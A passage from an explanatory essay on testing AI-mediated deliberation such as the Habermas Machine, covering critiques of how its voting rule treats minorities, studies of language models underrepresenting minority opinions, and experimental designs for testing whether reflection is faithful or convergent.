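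The measurement is also coarse. One participant may oppose a lower voting age because she thinks teenagers are easily led, and another because he wants every adult right to begin at the same age. Both could be at the same point on the line, and a statement could leave out either person's reason without changing its own position.

### Later criticism of the minority result

An average weight can hide very unequal treatment. If a mediator ignored the minority in half of all groups and gave it a weight of 0.58 in the other half, the average would still be 0.29. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the finding holds only on average, and that the machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority.

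One proposal gives every coalition within a group a guarantee, based on what social choice theorists call the *proportional veto core*. A coalition that makes up a share *s* of the group can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − *s* of the possible statements to it. In a group of five, a single dissenter could block any statement that she ranks below more than 80% of the possible statements, but she couldn't choose the result.

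The choice of rule can matter a great deal. In an example from Chooi and colleagues, an AI system produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone considers the neutral statements interchangeable, the Schulze method selects the insult. The veto rule lets the minority block it. When Chooi and colleagues compared rules on simulated preferences, the Schulze method sometimes picked statements that were poor by their standard. They didn't repeat the experiment with people, so their results show what the rule allows, but not how often the Habermas Machine mistreats a minority.

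In a letter to *Science*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg observed that different ways of combining preferences can produce very different collective choices "from the same inputs" (quoted in Pearce, *What if everybody argued at the same time?*). This is the changed-process test applied to a group. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they also worried that participants might trust the machine because they overestimate its objectivity. If so, the participants' approval is weaker evidence that the statements were faithful to their opinions.

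Other AI systems have represented minorities less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models that summarised people's opinions on public questions. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Opinions from people who thought they were in the minority scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on a question about tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on a question about how AI changes life. Randomly chosen sets of opinions differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the minority's smaller size can't explain the gaps.

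The researchers also used software to identify minorities by finding opinions that were unusual in content. These opinions scored lower too, but their overlap with the opinions of writers who felt outnumbered was below 10%. A process could therefore represent one minority well and neglect the other, so the tester has to decide which matters.

None of this tests the Habermas Machine directly. The 18 models wrote summaries without holding a simulated election or asking anyone for critiques, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters. No one seems to have independently replicated the rise from 0.29 to 0.36 yet, so it is best regarded as an early result. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that the questions and data are public, so a replication would be fairly easy to attempt. A researcher could also measure each participant's influence directly by removing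 one participant's critique at a time and seeing how much the statement changes.

### What people can test now

All six tests are possible for a process that runs on a computer, such as the Habermas Machine or the model by Beisbart and colleagues. Human reflection is harder to test because a person can't start over from her original view. Once Mira has heard an argument, she can't hear it for the first time in a different order.

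The test of reasons needs only one run. Mira could record her commitments and standards before a year of reflection, keep a diary of what she gives up and why, and have someone else compare the diary with the original record. Researchers could also try a rough version of the coherent-input test by finding people whose views are stable and well informed, and checking whether reflection changes those views when the people get no new information.

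Researchers could also compare groups. They could randomly assign people to hear the same arguments in different orders, or correct a false belief in one group before reflection begins and in another only afterwards. One participant in the debate about basins of attraction suggested holding retreats for moral reflection, surveying people in detail beforehand, and checking whether clusters in their initial answers predicted where they ended up. If the initial answers predicted nothing, that would support the objection, provided the survey had covered the right things.

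But comparisons between groups can miss effects on individuals. Suppose half of all people would keep a promise to a dead parent only if they heard the argument for it first, and the other half only if they heard it last. If a large experiment gave each order to a different group, about 50% of each group would keep the promise. The researchers would find no average effect of order, although order had decided the outcome for every participant. To discover this, they would have to run the same person's reflection in both orders.

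A strict version of the single-change test also requires repeated runs, because there is no Mira who loves music, and another woman who does will differ from her in other ways. Applying the constant-output test to human reflection would require starting it from views that nobody holds, and applying the foreign-input test would require starting it from a mind that isn't human.

A tester can restart an AI simulation of a person as often as they like, but the simulation may reflect differently from the person. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that simulated groups reached full agreement more often than human ones. A tester who relied on such simulations could conclude that reflection brings people together when only the simulations converge. The human rate of full agreement also depended on how the researchers counted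 silent members and final answers, and ranged from 24% to 57% for groups drawn from the same set of 100. Anyone who tests for convergence should therefore decide beforehand what will count as the same output.
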